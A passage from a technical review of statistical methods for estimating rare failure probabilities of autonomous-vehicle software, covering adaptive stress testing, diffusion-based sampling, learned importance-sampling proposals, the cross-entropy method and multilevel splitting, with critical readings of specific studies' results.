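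Again, the share of generated runs that fail does not indicate risk. It is highest for the south and lowest for the north, even though the true failure rate for the north is about 500 times that for the south. The Monte Carlo rates are valid only for the assumed sensor, because the experimenters chose its noise level to produce a reasonable number of failures.

### The commercial truck

These experiments all used simple driving models or classical control systems. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues reported the first use of both methods on a commercial planner, the part of the driving software that decides where the truck should go. Three of the nine authors work at Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks that also supported the study. The planner samples long-range paths, chooses one using a hierarchy of rules, and refines it by numerical optimisation. It also has safety overrides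 and separate modes for departure, highway driving and arrival. Nothing in this description involves a neural network, so the study tests the search methods on strong driving software but not on a learned controller.

The planner ran unmodified in a commercial simulator, Object Sim. In the test scenario, a car cuts into the truck's lane, and the planner receives the car's position with errors. The sideways errors have a spread of 0.2 metres plus 0.6 percent of the sideways distance, and are smaller than the errors along the road. The abstract mentions collisions in merge and cut-in manoeuvres, but the results cover only the cut-in and two variants of it, one five metres closer and one five metres farther.

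Under nominal errors, the Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1 percent of runs, compared with none of the 2,000 for the commercial planner. The two searches each had 1,000 training runs and 300 test runs:

| Method | Total computing time | Test runs with a collision | Average log-density of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 26.2 hours | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 14.5 hours | 94.6% | −2,870 |
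| Diffusion-based sampling | 16.8 hours | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both the diffusion model and adaptive stress testing clearly beat plain Monte Carlo at finding collisions. Half of the diffusion model's training runs were nominal draws, which gave it a starting sample. The totals leave out the tuning of adaptive stress testing, which took 4,500 runs (15 settings of 300 runs each), more than twice the Monte Carlo budget. Adaptive stress testing could find crashes without this tuning, since even the worst settings produced collisions in 3 percent of their runs.

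Adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely collisions, but it did this much worse than the diffusion model. The average log-density of its collisions was about 1,380 lower. If these are natural logarithms, its typical collision had a nominal density about 10⁶⁰⁰ times smaller. The diffusion model's collisions were about as likely as ordinary nominal runs. The cause may be the size of the penalty for a run without a collision. In the tuning runs, raising the fixed part of this penalty from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of collisions from 45 to 96 percent, while their average log-density fell from −2,465 to −5,360. The two values in between did not follow a smooth trend. With a large penalty, the adversary gains more from ensuring a crash than from keeping its errors plausible.

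The trained adversary also caused a collision in all 100 runs of each variant of the cut-in. Warner and colleagues take this as a sign that the error pattern generalises. The pattern does generalise, but errors this improbable might well overwhelm the planner in many situations.

The crashes from the diffusion model were also somewhat less violent, with a typical impact speed of about 11 metres per second compared with 13. Warner and colleagues classed four of its nine collisions as unavoidable, because at some point the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, and the other five as planner failures. On average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. The time-to-collision warning came 2.24 seconds before impact. The four crashes classed as unavoidable may therefore have been avoidable earlier, and the planner may have been at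 fault in those too.

### Grouping the truck's failures

An engineer can learn little about what to repair from a list of several hundred error sequences, so Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 300 failures from the trained adversary. The technique starts from the average error sequence and finds the pattern over time that accounts for the most variation between sequences, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. A few numbers, one per pattern, can then represent a whole sequence.

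Warner and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the failures into three groups. They then ran the analysis backwards to turn each group into a representative error sequence, which they call an eigenfailure. These sequences caused collisions again in every scenario tested, which makes them useful as repeatable tests. For errors along the road, though, the first three patterns explain only 40 percent of the variation.

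Warner and colleagues analysed only failures, so their results show how failures differ from one another, not how they differ from safe runs. The results therefore do not support their further inference that errors along the road matter more than sideways errors. They base it on the finding that errors along the road vary more between failures and form the separate groups. But if every collision required the same sideways error, that error would show up in the average and not in the variation. Warner and colleagues in fact report that a leftward error is necessary for a collision in the cut-in, and that sideways errors follow a consistent pattern.

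The eigenfailures also revealed a fault in the search. The adversary often pushed the perceived position to the right unnecessarily before the leftward error that causes the crash. The three groups therefore describe what this adversary learned to do, and the truck may also fail in ways the adversary never tried. The diffusion model's nine test collisions are too few for a comparable grouping.

### From collisions to a probability

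*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* uses "importance sampling" to mean drawing runs from altered probabilities, without the importance weights that would correct for the alteration. Its only estimates of failure probability are the plain Monte Carlo rates. Warner and colleagues say they aim to sample failures in proportion to their nominal probability, which does not require a probability estimate.

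The adversary draws each disturbance from a bell curve, so the tester knows both densities and can easily compute weights for its runs. But the result would probably be useless. Suppose the nominal errors at the crossing have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one metre, and an adversary shifts the mean to one metre at each of 100 timesteps. The logarithm of the weight then has a mean of −50 and a standard deviation of 10, so a typical weight is about 10⁻²². If the car needs errors this large to crash, these weights are correct and the failure probability is tiny. If smaller errors can also cause a crash, those crashes account for nearly all the failure probability, but the adversary almost never produces them.

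The truck appears to be the latter case, since the diffusion model found collisions that were far more likely than those the adversary found. A weighted estimate from the adversary's runs would therefore very likely be close to zero, whatever the true collision rate. Reinforcement learning can be used to estimate probabilities, but the training must then account for the weights.

For the diffusion model, even calculating the weights is harder, because many denoising paths can lead to the same disturbance sequence and the tester cannot simply read off the probability that the model assigns to it. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* lists the potential to compute such likelihoods as an advantage of diffusion models, but takes all its failure probabilities from plain Monte Carlo. Coverage would also matter, because a model like the one for the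 west side of the junction might hardly ever generate some of the failures that an estimate has to include. With only nine collisions in 300 runs, the truck estimate would have a relative error of about 33 percent even if all nine had equal and correct weights.

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, connect diffusion models to importance sampling more directly. Their method, DiffTilt, first trains a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and resulting trajectories, without aiming at failures. Call its distribution m(τ). A score S(τ), learned from simulator results, then steers the generation toward failure:

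q(τ) = m(τ) exp(βS(τ)) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets the strength of the steering. Only selected candidates go to the real simulator, whose results improve the score. This reduces the number of simulations, and a wrongly predicted trajectory cannot create a false failure, because a failure counts only if it occurs in the simulator.

Khandait and colleagues prove that steering raises the share of failures exactly when exp(βS) is higher on average for failures than for other runs. If p is the failure probability under m and the average is k times as high for failures as for other runs, the new share is kp/(kp + 1 − p). With p = 0.0001 and k = 1,000, about 9 percent of the generated runs fail. Applying the importance weight Z/exp(βS(τ)) to each run recovers the original failure probability of 0.0001.

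But this is the failure probability under the learned model m. To recover the failure probability under the nominal distribution n, the tester would have to multiply each weight by n(τ)/m(τ), which requires knowing both. Khandait and colleagues acknowledge that the learned model still differs from the true distribution, and that stronger steering may magnify the difference. Their stated purpose is falsification, where a mismatch can waste simulations but does not invalidate the failures found. Their tractor-trailer benchmark counts the vehicle reaching its goal as a failure, because that event is rare and its difficulty is easy to adjust. Its probability would measure how often random steering inputs park the trailer correctly.

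## Training a second policy to steer simulations toward failure

Reinforcement learning can produce a probability estimate if the policy is trained for well-behaved importance weights rather than the highest reward. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes training a second policy, the proposal policy, which observes the simulation and draws each disturbance from altered probabilities. Adaptive stress testing also does this, but the proposal policy learns to imitate an ideal rule under which a single run would give the exact failure probability, and the tester keeps the weight of every run.

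### The ideal steering rule

Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure if all further disturbances follow the nominal distribution. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 once the run has ended safely. In any other state it is the average over the possible next disturbances x:

v(s) = Σ n(x|s) v(s′)

Here s′ is the state that x leads to. At the starting state s₀, v(s₀) is the failure probability p. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, prove that the ideal proposal draws each disturbance with probability

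q(x|s) = n(x|s) v(s′) / v(s)

The tester multiplies each disturbance's nominal probability by the failure probability from the state it leads to, then divides by the failure probability from the current state. The equation for v ensures that the new probabilities add up to one. A disturbance that doubles the failure probability becomes twice as probable as it was nominally, and one that rules out failure gets probability zero, so every steered run fails.

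To find the weight of a run, multiply the steps together:

q(τ) = n(τ) × [v(s₁)/v(s₀)] × [v(s₂)/v(s₁)] × … × [v(s_T)/v(s_{T−1})] = n(τ) × v(s_T)/v(s₀)

All the values of v between v(s₀) and v(s_T) cancel. The run ends in failure, so v(s_T) is 1, and v(s₀) is p. The weight n(τ)/q(τ) is therefore p for every run, and the estimate has no variance. This is the same zero-variance proposal as before, divided into single steps that a simulator can carry out in order.

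The proof assumes that the state contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including the time left and any memory the controller keeps. It also assumes that the disturbances account for all the randomness, because the tester can't remove variance from a source they don't control. If the starting state is also random, the tester has to steer it in the same way, by multiplying the nominal probability of each starting state s₀ by v(s₀)/p.

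### A gap that shrinks or grows

Suppose the gap between a car and the vehicle ahead is 5 units. At each timestep it shrinks by 1 with probability 0.3 or grows by 1 with probability 0.7. The run ends in a crash at 0 and in an escape at 10. With r = 0.3/0.7, the crash probability from gap g is

v(g) = (r^g − r^10) / (1 − r^10)

This gives v(5) = 0.01425, v(4) = 0.03353 and v(6) = 0.00599. The ideal rule therefore raises the probability that the first step closes the gap from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.03353/0.01425, or about 0.71. This probability is 0.79 at a gap of 8 and exactly 1 at a gap of 9, because another step that widens the gap would end the run safely.

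A crash in five straight steps has a nominal probability of 0.00243 and a steered probability of 0.1705. For a particular crash that includes one growing step, the probabilities are 0.00051 and 0.0358. The ratio of nominal to steered probability is 0.01425 in both cases.

In this example, a fixed rule does nearly as well. If the gap closes with probability 0.7 at every step, 98.6 percent of runs crash, each with a weight of 0.01446. Reacting to the state matters more when a system can fail in several ways. The ideal rule for toppling a balanced pole pushes left and right equally often at first, then mostly the way the pole is leaning. If a fixed rule pushes equally often to both sides, the pushes largely cancel, and if it pushes steadily to one side, it misses the falls to the other.

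### Solving small traffic scenes and combining them

The rule is circular because it requires v at every state, including the starting state, where v is the number the tester wants to estimate. However, the tester can steer with an approximation of v and use the importance weights to correct for its errors, although this adds some variance to the estimate.

In a small enough problem, dynamic programming can calculate v directly. It starts from the failure states, where v is 1, and works backwards through the states that lead to them. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer applied it to a car turning left at a T-junction. The car follows a modified Intelligent Driver Model, not a learned controller. In each 0.18-second timestep, another driver may brake or accelerate unexpectedly, switch a turn signal on or off, or change their mind about turning. The experimenters had no driving data for these disturbances,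 so they assumed each had a probability between 0.001 and 0.01.

They divided position and speed into 15 values each, which gives 900 states per vehicle, or 810,000 for two vehicles. With five vehicles there would be about 6 × 10¹⁴ states, too many to calculate. They therefore split the five-car scene into four pairs, each consisting of the tested car and one other, and solved each pair separately. A neural network then combined the results:

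v(s) ≈ w₀(s) v_base(s) + w₁(s) v₁(s) + … + w₄(s) v₄(s)

The four values v₁ to v₄ come from the pairs, and v_base is a correction learned from scratch. The weights w sum to one and depend on the state, so the network can emphasise whichever car matters most at the moment. Training used steered runs of the full scene, with importance weights to correct for the steering.

| Method | Two cars: runs that crash | Average log-likelihood | Five cars: runs that crash | Average log-likelihood |
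|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally probable | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

Steering with the approximate v raised the share of crashes about 20-fold with two cars and 200-fold with five, and these crashes were much more likely than those found by drawing every disturbance with equal probability. With exact values of v, every run would crash. Some runs must have avoided a crash partly because of the coarse grid and the recombination, and perhaps also because no crash was possible from some starting positions in the two-car scene.

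Four drivers with seven options each can produce 2,401 joint disturbances per timestep. To keep the search manageable, the experimenters let only one driver deviate at a time, which leaves 28. This excludes crashes in which two drivers deviate at once, so a probability estimate based on samples from this proposal distribution would omit them too. The experimenters stopped at finding crashes and listed a low-variance probability estimate as future work.

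### Why maximising reward leads to a single crash

When there are too many states to list, a neural network has to learn the steering from simulated runs. Estimating the probability of failure requires sampling all the failures in the right proportions, and ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this. Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020), who work in statistical physics, explain in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* that it tends to produce a deterministic policy, one that always makes the same choice in the same state. Such a policy generates only the trajectory with the highest reward.

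Adaptive stress testing rewards a run with the logarithm of its nominal probability, plus a fixed bonus for a crash. In the gap example, leaving the bonus aside, a policy that closes the gap at every step earns 5 × log 0.3 = −6.0. The ideal rule earns −11.6 on average, because many of its crashes take longer and are individually less likely, so training favours the policy that always closes the gap. Every run of that policy is the same crash with the same weight, 0.00243. The estimate of the crash probability would have no scatter, but it would be about one-sixth of the true value, because the policy never produces the slower crashes.

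Rose and colleagues change the reward by subtracting the logarithm of the probability that the policy itself gives to each step. A policy that always makes the same choice gains nothing from this, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, so it still earns −6.0. But a run under the ideal rule now earns log(n(τ)/q(τ)) = log p = −4.25, which is the highest possible average among policies that always crash. Training on the new reward therefore favours the ideal rule. It also gives a lower limit on log p along the way. (In practice, Rose and colleagues had to soften the target by letting runs that miss the condition count a little, so the limit then applies to a slightly different quantity.)

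Both this method and that of Corso, Kim and colleagues minimise a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Rose and colleagues average over the policy's own runs, which are easy to generate, while Corso, Kim and colleagues average over the true failures. If a system has two equally probable failure modes and a proposal reproduces one perfectly but never produces the other, the first divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69, but the second is infinite. The second is the safer target for an estimate because it penalises a missing mode much more heavily.

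### Learning the rule from weighted runs

The tester cannot draw true failures directly, so Corso, Kim and colleagues approximate the average with weighted runs. Their policy-gradient algorithm, which did better in their tests, works as follows:

1. Simulate a batch of 200 runs with the current proposal policy, and record each run's importance weight and how close it came to failure.
2. Set a provisional failure threshold so that a fixed share of the runs counts as failures.
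3. Adjust the network to make the disturbances in those runs more probable, in proportion to each run's weight.
4. Repeat, tightening the threshold until it reaches actual failure. When the budget is used up, estimate p from the weights of all actual failures, including those from early batches.

The weight in step 3 prevents the policy from learning whichever crash is easiest to cause, because a crash that needs very improbable disturbances has a tiny weight and hardly affects the network. Changing the proposal from batch to batch doesn't bias the estimate, because the tester fixes each proposal before drawing a batch from it.

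The second algorithm is value-based. It learns Q(s, x), the probability of failure after disturbance x in state s, and applies the ideal rule with Q in place of v(s′). When there are only a few disturbances, it can calculate the new probabilities directly. When disturbances are continuous, it fits a bell curve to them. The algorithm learns from single steps. In the gap example, it would update its value for a gap of 2 using its current values for gaps of 1 and 3, without waiting for the run to end. This lets it reuse old runs, but an error in one value can spread to others.

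A proposal shaped like a bell curve has a single peak, so it cannot favour pushing the pole to the left and to the right at the same time. Corso, Kim and colleagues therefore train several proposals at once, a technique called multiple importance sampling. After each batch, they assign every run to the proposal most likely to have produced it, and update each proposal only with the runs assigned to it. One proposal can then specialise in falls to the left and another in falls to the right.

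The weight of a run also changes. Its denominator is now the average probability under all M proposals:

w(τ) = n(τ) / [(1/M) Σ q_m(τ)]

Suppose a particular fall to the right has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the nominal distribution, 10⁻¹² under the left-pushing proposal and 10⁻⁴ under the right-pushing one. If the left-pushing proposal produced this fall, the ordinary weight would be 1,000, and this one run would dominate the estimate. Dividing the nominal probability by the average of the two proposal probabilities instead gives a weight of 0.00002, whichever proposal produced the run.

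### Results on a balanced pendulum

The benchmark is an inverted pendulum, kept upright by a simple rule-based controller while random torques disturb it. A run has 20 timesteps and covers one second. In one version the torque takes one of a few fixed values, and in the other it follows a bell curve. From 5 million plain runs of each version, Corso, Kim and colleagues obtained reference failure probabilities of 2.53 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. They then gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated every experiment ten times. The table shows the average error as a share of the reference value:

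| Method | Fixed torques: 1 proposal | 2 | 4 | Continuous torques: 1 proposal | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 99% | – | – | 103% | – | – |
| Cross-entropy method | 51% | 62% | 52% | 52% | 25% | 34% |
| Policy gradient | 22% | 18% | 11% | 51% | 10% | 14% |
| Value-based | 43% | 35% | 37% | 56% | 30% | 34% |

This version of the cross-entropy method uses the same disturbance probabilities in every state. At its best, the policy-gradient algorithm was more than twice as accurate as the cross-entropy method. Plain Monte Carlo would need a few million runs to match that accuracy.

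The reference values are based on about 127 and 98 failures, so they have relative errors of about 9 and 10 percent. The best results in the table are therefore about as accurate as a comparison with these values can establish. With fixed torques and four proposals, the average error and the average bias are both 11 percent, so all or nearly all of the ten estimates must have been too high. A reference value that is too low would explain much of this overestimate.

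With continuous torques and a single proposal, the policy-gradient estimates were too low by 51 percent on average, with a standard deviation of only 2 percent across the ten repetitions. The proposal tended to find falls to one side only, and if both sides are equally likely, it missed half the failure probability. A tester who saw only the ten estimates could not have detected the error from their spread. The method is still technically unbiased, because a bell curve gives every torque some probability, but ten repetitions are far too few to show this.

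Other additions helped less than theory suggests. Defensive importance sampling uses the nominal distribution as one of the proposals, which limits the worst-case variance. It raised the average error in seven of twelve settings and lowered it in three, probably because the nominal runs use up part of the simulation budget but almost never contain a failure. A learned baseline, which usually steadies policy-gradient training, raised the error from 10 to 93 percent for two proposals with continuous torques. However, training the proposal to resemble the nominal distribution before the search helped in most cases.

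The pendulum has only one disturbance per timestep, and its controller doesn't use a neural network. Both algorithms failed in early trials with many disturbances per timestep. A traffic scene with several road users and noisy sensors would also have many, so the study supports the principle but does not yet support using it on driving software.

### How weights become unstable over long runs

The pendulum runs are also short, at 20 timesteps, compared with 600 for a minute of driving at ten timesteps per second. A run's weight is the product of one ratio per timestep. If these ratios are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.05, the weight of a run of T timesteps has a variance of 1.05^T − 1. This is about 1.7 for 20 timesteps and about 5 × 10¹² for 600. At 600 timesteps, most runs have weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on a few rare runs with large weights.

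Under the ideal rule, this doesn't happen, because the ratios are not independent and cancel along the run. With an approximation u(s) in place of v(s), the cancellation is incomplete, and the weight of a failing run becomes

w(τ) = u(s₀) × c(s₀) × c(s₁) × … × c(s_{T−1}), where c(s) = Σ n(x|s) u(s′) / u(s)

The factor c(s) compares the value at s with the average of the values one step later. It would be 1 if u were correct. Small deviations from 1 multiply over the run and differ between runs, so a network that looks accurate at each state may still be a poor guide for a long run.

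Steering too strongly has a similar effect. In the gap example, suppose the proposal closes the gap with probability 0.95 instead of about 0.7. Almost every run then crashes, 77 percent of them in five steps. But crashes in which the gap grows in four or more steps make up 38 percent of the true crash probability, and only about one steered run in 760 produces one. Each extra pair of growing and closing steps multiplies a run's weight by 4.4. Most sets of 100 runs would contain none of these slow crashes, and the average estimate from those sets would be about 0.0088 instead of the true 0.0143. If a run can last indefinitely, the variance of the estimate is infinite for any fixed closing probability above about 0.8.

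Unstable weights also interfere with training. The policy-gradient algorithm multiplies every update by the weight of the whole run, so one unusual run can push the network in the wrong direction. The value-based algorithm needs only the weight up to the current state. This should help in long runs, but the pendulum runs are too short to test it. Rose and colleagues note that many reinforcement-learning methods leave out the weight of the past and accept biased updates. A tester can do the same during training without biasing the estimate, as long as the final calculation includes the full weights.

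### When the learned value is itself the estimate

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the ideal rule differently. Its method, accelerated policy evaluation, updates its approximation of v after every timestep and recalculates the steering from the new values. Each disturbance has a minimum probability, which keeps the single-step weights bounded. When a run reaches the rare event or ends safely, the method starts another. After the last run, it reports the learned value at the starting state as the failure probability.

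Xu, Huang and colleagues prove that the values and the steering both converge to the correct ones when the states and actions are few enough to store in a table. They tested their method on a small grid world, where an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning had to reach a goal while avoiding moving lava. The failure probability was about 0.004, and the method needed an average of 552 runs to reach a stable estimate, compared with 19,306 for plain Monte Carlo.

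For continuous problems, which the proof doesn't cover, the method uses a Gaussian process (a statistical method of interpolating between data points) to represent v and a neural network to represent the steering. In one test, a car turns left across a junction at constant speed while another vehicle approaches, and the true crash probability is 1.70 × 10⁻⁶. After about 1,000 runs, of which the steering eventually made 75 percent crash, the average estimate over five repetitions was 2.78 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of 2.88 × 10⁻⁶, so the method gives the order of magnitude at best. Still, plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.8 million runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a crash.

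Two other methods in this test, plain Monte Carlo and a version of the cross-entropy method, returned an estimate of zero every time. On the study's combined measure of bias and scatter, where lower is better, an estimate of zero scores 1.70 millionths and the new method scores 3.07 millionths. This ranking is misleading because an estimate of zero is a poor basis for approving a car. A version of accelerated policy evaluation that divides the continuous states into a grid gave an average estimate of 0.0024, over 1,000 times too high.

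The new method loses its advantage over plain Monte Carlo on a simulated lunar lander with a failure probability of 0.0013. Both methods gave nearly unbiased estimates, but the standard deviation was 0.0013 for the new method and 0.0004 for plain Monte Carlo. The new method is nevertheless described in the study's text as having the lower variance.

The failure of the grid version points to a basic difference from the method of Corso, Kim and colleagues. Importance weights correct a learned function's errors when it only steers the runs, but if the tester reports the function's own value, any error in that value becomes an error in the estimate, and the sampling no longer guarantees that the estimate is unbiased. A cautious tester could freeze the steering that Xu, Huang and colleagues trained and compute a weighted estimate from new runs.

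### The same rule in statistical physics

Physicists face a similar problem with events such as protein folding, which almost never occur in a direct simulation. Rose and colleagues tested their methods on a random walker that takes 100 steps up or down and must return to its starting point without going below it. About one walk in 640 does so by chance.

Some of the methods based their updates on the outcome of the whole walk, while another used single steps and learned values. The single-step method did best on every measure, including the share of successful walks and their variety. The whole-walk methods sometimes received extremely negative rewards early in training, after which the walker behaved almost deterministically for a long time. When a neural network replaced the table of values, successful walks became common but less varied than they should have been, and training became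 unstable when it ran longer.

*Reinforcement learning of rare diffusive dynamics* (2021) extends the approach to particles that move continuously under random jolts, where an additional force does the steering. Du, He and colleagues learn a similar force in *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026). They start from the committor, the probability that a molecule reaches one specified state before another. In the gap example, this corresponds to the probability of a crash before an escape. In continuous time, the ideal steering rule becomes a push proportional to the gradient of the committor's logarithm.

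Their training also avoids long runs by cutting each simulation off after a limited time and using the learned value at the cut-off point in place of the unknown outcome, so a training run need not reach either state. They applied this to systems as large as a small protein in water, with thousands of atoms.

This is much larger than anything in the pendulum or junction experiments, but molecular simulation gives the experimenter more control. The experimenter knows the equations of motion and can apply a force to the particles at every moment. Corso, Kim and colleagues make the same point about the work of Rose and colleagues, which assumes the tester can freely choose each next state. A driving simulator usually lets the tester change only certain inputs, and the vehicle's software determines much of what happens next.

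## Estimating the crash rate of highway driving software in stages

In a road simulator, the tester often controls little beyond the settings of a run, such as the weather and the driving style of the other cars. Between 2018 and 2020, Aman Sinha and Matthew O'Kelly worked with various colleagues on three studies that estimate failure rates by varying such settings. All three reach failure in stages, through less dangerous and more common events.

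### Refitting the traffic around a learned driver

O'Kelly and colleagues put the tested car among five others on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. More than 400 numbers define a run. Some set each vehicle's starting position, angle and speed, and 404 are weights in the neural network that drives the other cars. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several versions of this network to imitate drivers filmed on real highways, then fitted a bell curve to the weights. Each draw from the curve gives the surrounding cars a slightly different driving style.

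They tested two learned controllers. One relies mainly on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and the other also uses camera images. To find a proposal distribution, they used the cross-entropy method, which for the lidar controller worked as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 runs from the current proposal.
2. Keep the most dangerous 1 percent, judged by the shortest time to collision at any point in the run.
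3. Refit the proposal to these runs, counting each in proportion to its importance weight.
4. Repeat for 100 rounds, then choose the proposal whose most dangerous 1 percent came closest to a collision.
5. Draw 100,000 new runs from this proposal and compute the weighted estimate from them.

For a bell curve of fixed width, refitting moves the centre toward the weighted average of the runs kept in step 2. The final estimate is unbiased because step 5 uses only new draws.

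O'Kelly and colleagues kept the proposals close to the nominal distribution by letting the centre of the bell curve move by at most 0.01 for each network weight. They did this partly to keep the simulated drivers human-like and partly because importance weights become unstable with so many parameters. Even so, the method learned to box in the tested car and to make the vehicles behind it 20 percent faster.

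### What the gain of 2 to 20 times leaves out

The learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain Monte Carlo, with the largest gains for the rarest events. The table shows the estimated number of events per million runs, with standard errors. An event is a run in which the time to collision falls to or below the threshold.

| Controller and threshold | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method |
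|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| Lidar, 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| Lidar, 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| Lidar, 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| Camera, 0.22 s | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 |
| Camera, 0.23 s | 206 ± 62 | 130 ± 29 |
| Camera, 0.24 s | 432 ± 90 | 190 ± 31 |
| Camera, 0.25 s | 675 ± 113 | 452 ± 135 |

The plain Monte Carlo estimates come from 1.3 million runs for the lidar controller and 50,000 for the camera controller. The cross-entropy estimates come from 100,000 and 50,000 final draws, respectively, excluding the runs used to learn the proposal, which numbered 500,000 for the lidar controller. With all 600,000 of those lidar runs, plain Monte Carlo would have a standard error of about 5 per million at the rarest threshold, lower than the 8.9 in the table for cross-entropy.

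The cross-entropy method compares more favourably with plain Monte Carlo on the camera controller. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the tuning from the lidar controller and needed only 20,000 learning runs. With the same total of 70,000 runs, plain Monte Carlo would have a standard error of roughly 30 to 40 per million at the rarest threshold, compared with 18 for the cross-entropy method. Using fewer runs also matters most for this controller, because simulations with the camera take about 15 times as long.

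Seven of the eight cross-entropy estimates are lower than the plain ones. The estimates for each controller share the same runs, so this is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, but two of the differences are about 2.5 standard errors. A proposal distribution that rarely samples some of the failures typically gives low estimates. The learned distributions of starting conditions had half the variance of the nominal ones, which taper to zero at both ends of a fixed range. A symmetric distribution of the same type with half the variance tapers so steeply that the estimate would have infinite variance if failures can start near the ends of the range.

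These figures are also not quite crash rates, because O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the tested car but ended the run when its body touched something. If the front bumper is two metres from the centre and the car hits another at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time to collision is still 0.2 seconds at impact. A threshold of 0.14 seconds would miss this crash but catch many sideswipes.

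### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

O'Kelly and colleagues left it to future work to try methods that cope better with many dimensions. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) then used multilevel splitting in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. This method needs neither a proposal distribution nor importance weights, and railway researchers also use it on signalling models.

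Let f be the shortest time to collision in a run, and choose levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K, of which the last is the failure threshold. A run can only reach a level by passing all the earlier ones, so

p = P(f < L₁) × P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) × … × P(f < L_K | f < L_{K−1})

Each factor is the fraction of runs passing one level that also pass the next. Suppose there are six levels and one run in ten passes each, so p = 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 runs per level, the squared relative error of one factor is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the six estimates are independent, their squared errors add up to about 0.054, for a relative error of about 23 percent. This takes 6,000 runs, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 18.5 million for the same relative error.

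It is difficult to obtain 1,000 runs that have already passed the earlier levels. Splitting produces them by copying the runs that pass. If 100 runs pass the first level, the tester makes ten copies of each. The copies must then diverge, or the next stage will only examine the same 100 runs again.

In simulators that add random noise throughout a run, the tester can restart each copy from the moment the original passed the level, with new noise from then on. This doesn't help in a deterministic simulator, because every copy repeats the original to the end. Norden and colleagues made their simulator deterministic so that they could repeat their experiments, and therefore needed another source of randomness.

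They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes small random changes to a copy's settings, such as slightly heavier rain or a faster car behind. The simulator then runs the copy again from the start. In the simplest version, if the new run does not pass the level, the copy keeps its old settings. If it passes, the tester compares the nominal probabilities of the new and old settings. The tester always accepts new settings that are more probable, and accepts settings that are half as probable half the time. This rule preserves the nominal proportions among the runs past the level.

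The tester rarely knows in advance where to put the levels, so adaptive multilevel splitting sets them during the test. In each round, it sorts the runs by danger and discards a fixed percentage, safest first. The score of the most dangerous run discarded becomes the new level. It then replaces the discarded runs with altered copies of the remaining ones. If it discards 10 percent of the runs, the round multiplies the estimate by 0.9.

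### When splitting is unbiased

If the levels are fixed in advance, splitting gives unbiased estimates even when the copies remain correlated, though correlation makes the estimates vary more. When 100 of 1,000 runs survive and each gets ten copies, each copy counts as one-tenth of a run. Copying therefore leaves the expected total unchanged, as do changes that preserve the nominal proportions.

Adaptive levels depend on the same runs that the tester later copies, so this argument no longer applies. The method is still provably unbiased in an ideal case, where the algorithm discards one of N runs at a time and replaces it with an independent draw from all possible runs past the new level. If it takes M discards until every run is a failure, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)^M.

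To find its average, measure the danger of a run by −log of the nominal probability that another run is more dangerous. On this scale, the gaps between successive discards are independent random waiting times with an average of 1/N, and failure begins at log(1/p). M therefore follows a Poisson distribution with mean N log(1/p), and the average estimate is

E[(1 − 1/N)^M] = exp(−N log(1/p) × 1/N) = p

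The squared relative error is approximately log(1/p)/N. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, the relative error is 12 percent, after about 13,800 discards. Norden and colleagues base their claim of unbiasedness on *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2015), which covers this setting and also allows several discards per round.

However, small changes to copied settings don't produce the independent draws that the ideal case assumes. An adaptive algorithm that relies on them generally gives a biased estimate, though the bias shrinks as the number of runs grows. The claim that the OpenPilot estimate is unbiased is therefore only approximately true.

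Correlation between the copies can be a bigger problem than this bias. If 1,000 copies give only as much information as 100 independent runs, the relative error in the six-level example rises from 23 to 73 percent. Norden and colleagues also acknowledge that the failure modes they find depend on the number of runs and on how freely the copies move away from the originals. If all the runs that survive an early level belong to one failure mode, small changes to them may never lead to another.

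Structural engineers call this form of splitting "subset simulation". *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) describes a variant that draws new runs from a fitted proposal distribution instead of altering copies of earlier runs. This avoids the dependence between copies, but with a single proposal distribution, the runs can concentrate on one failure mode and miss the others.

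### OpenPilot in sun and rain

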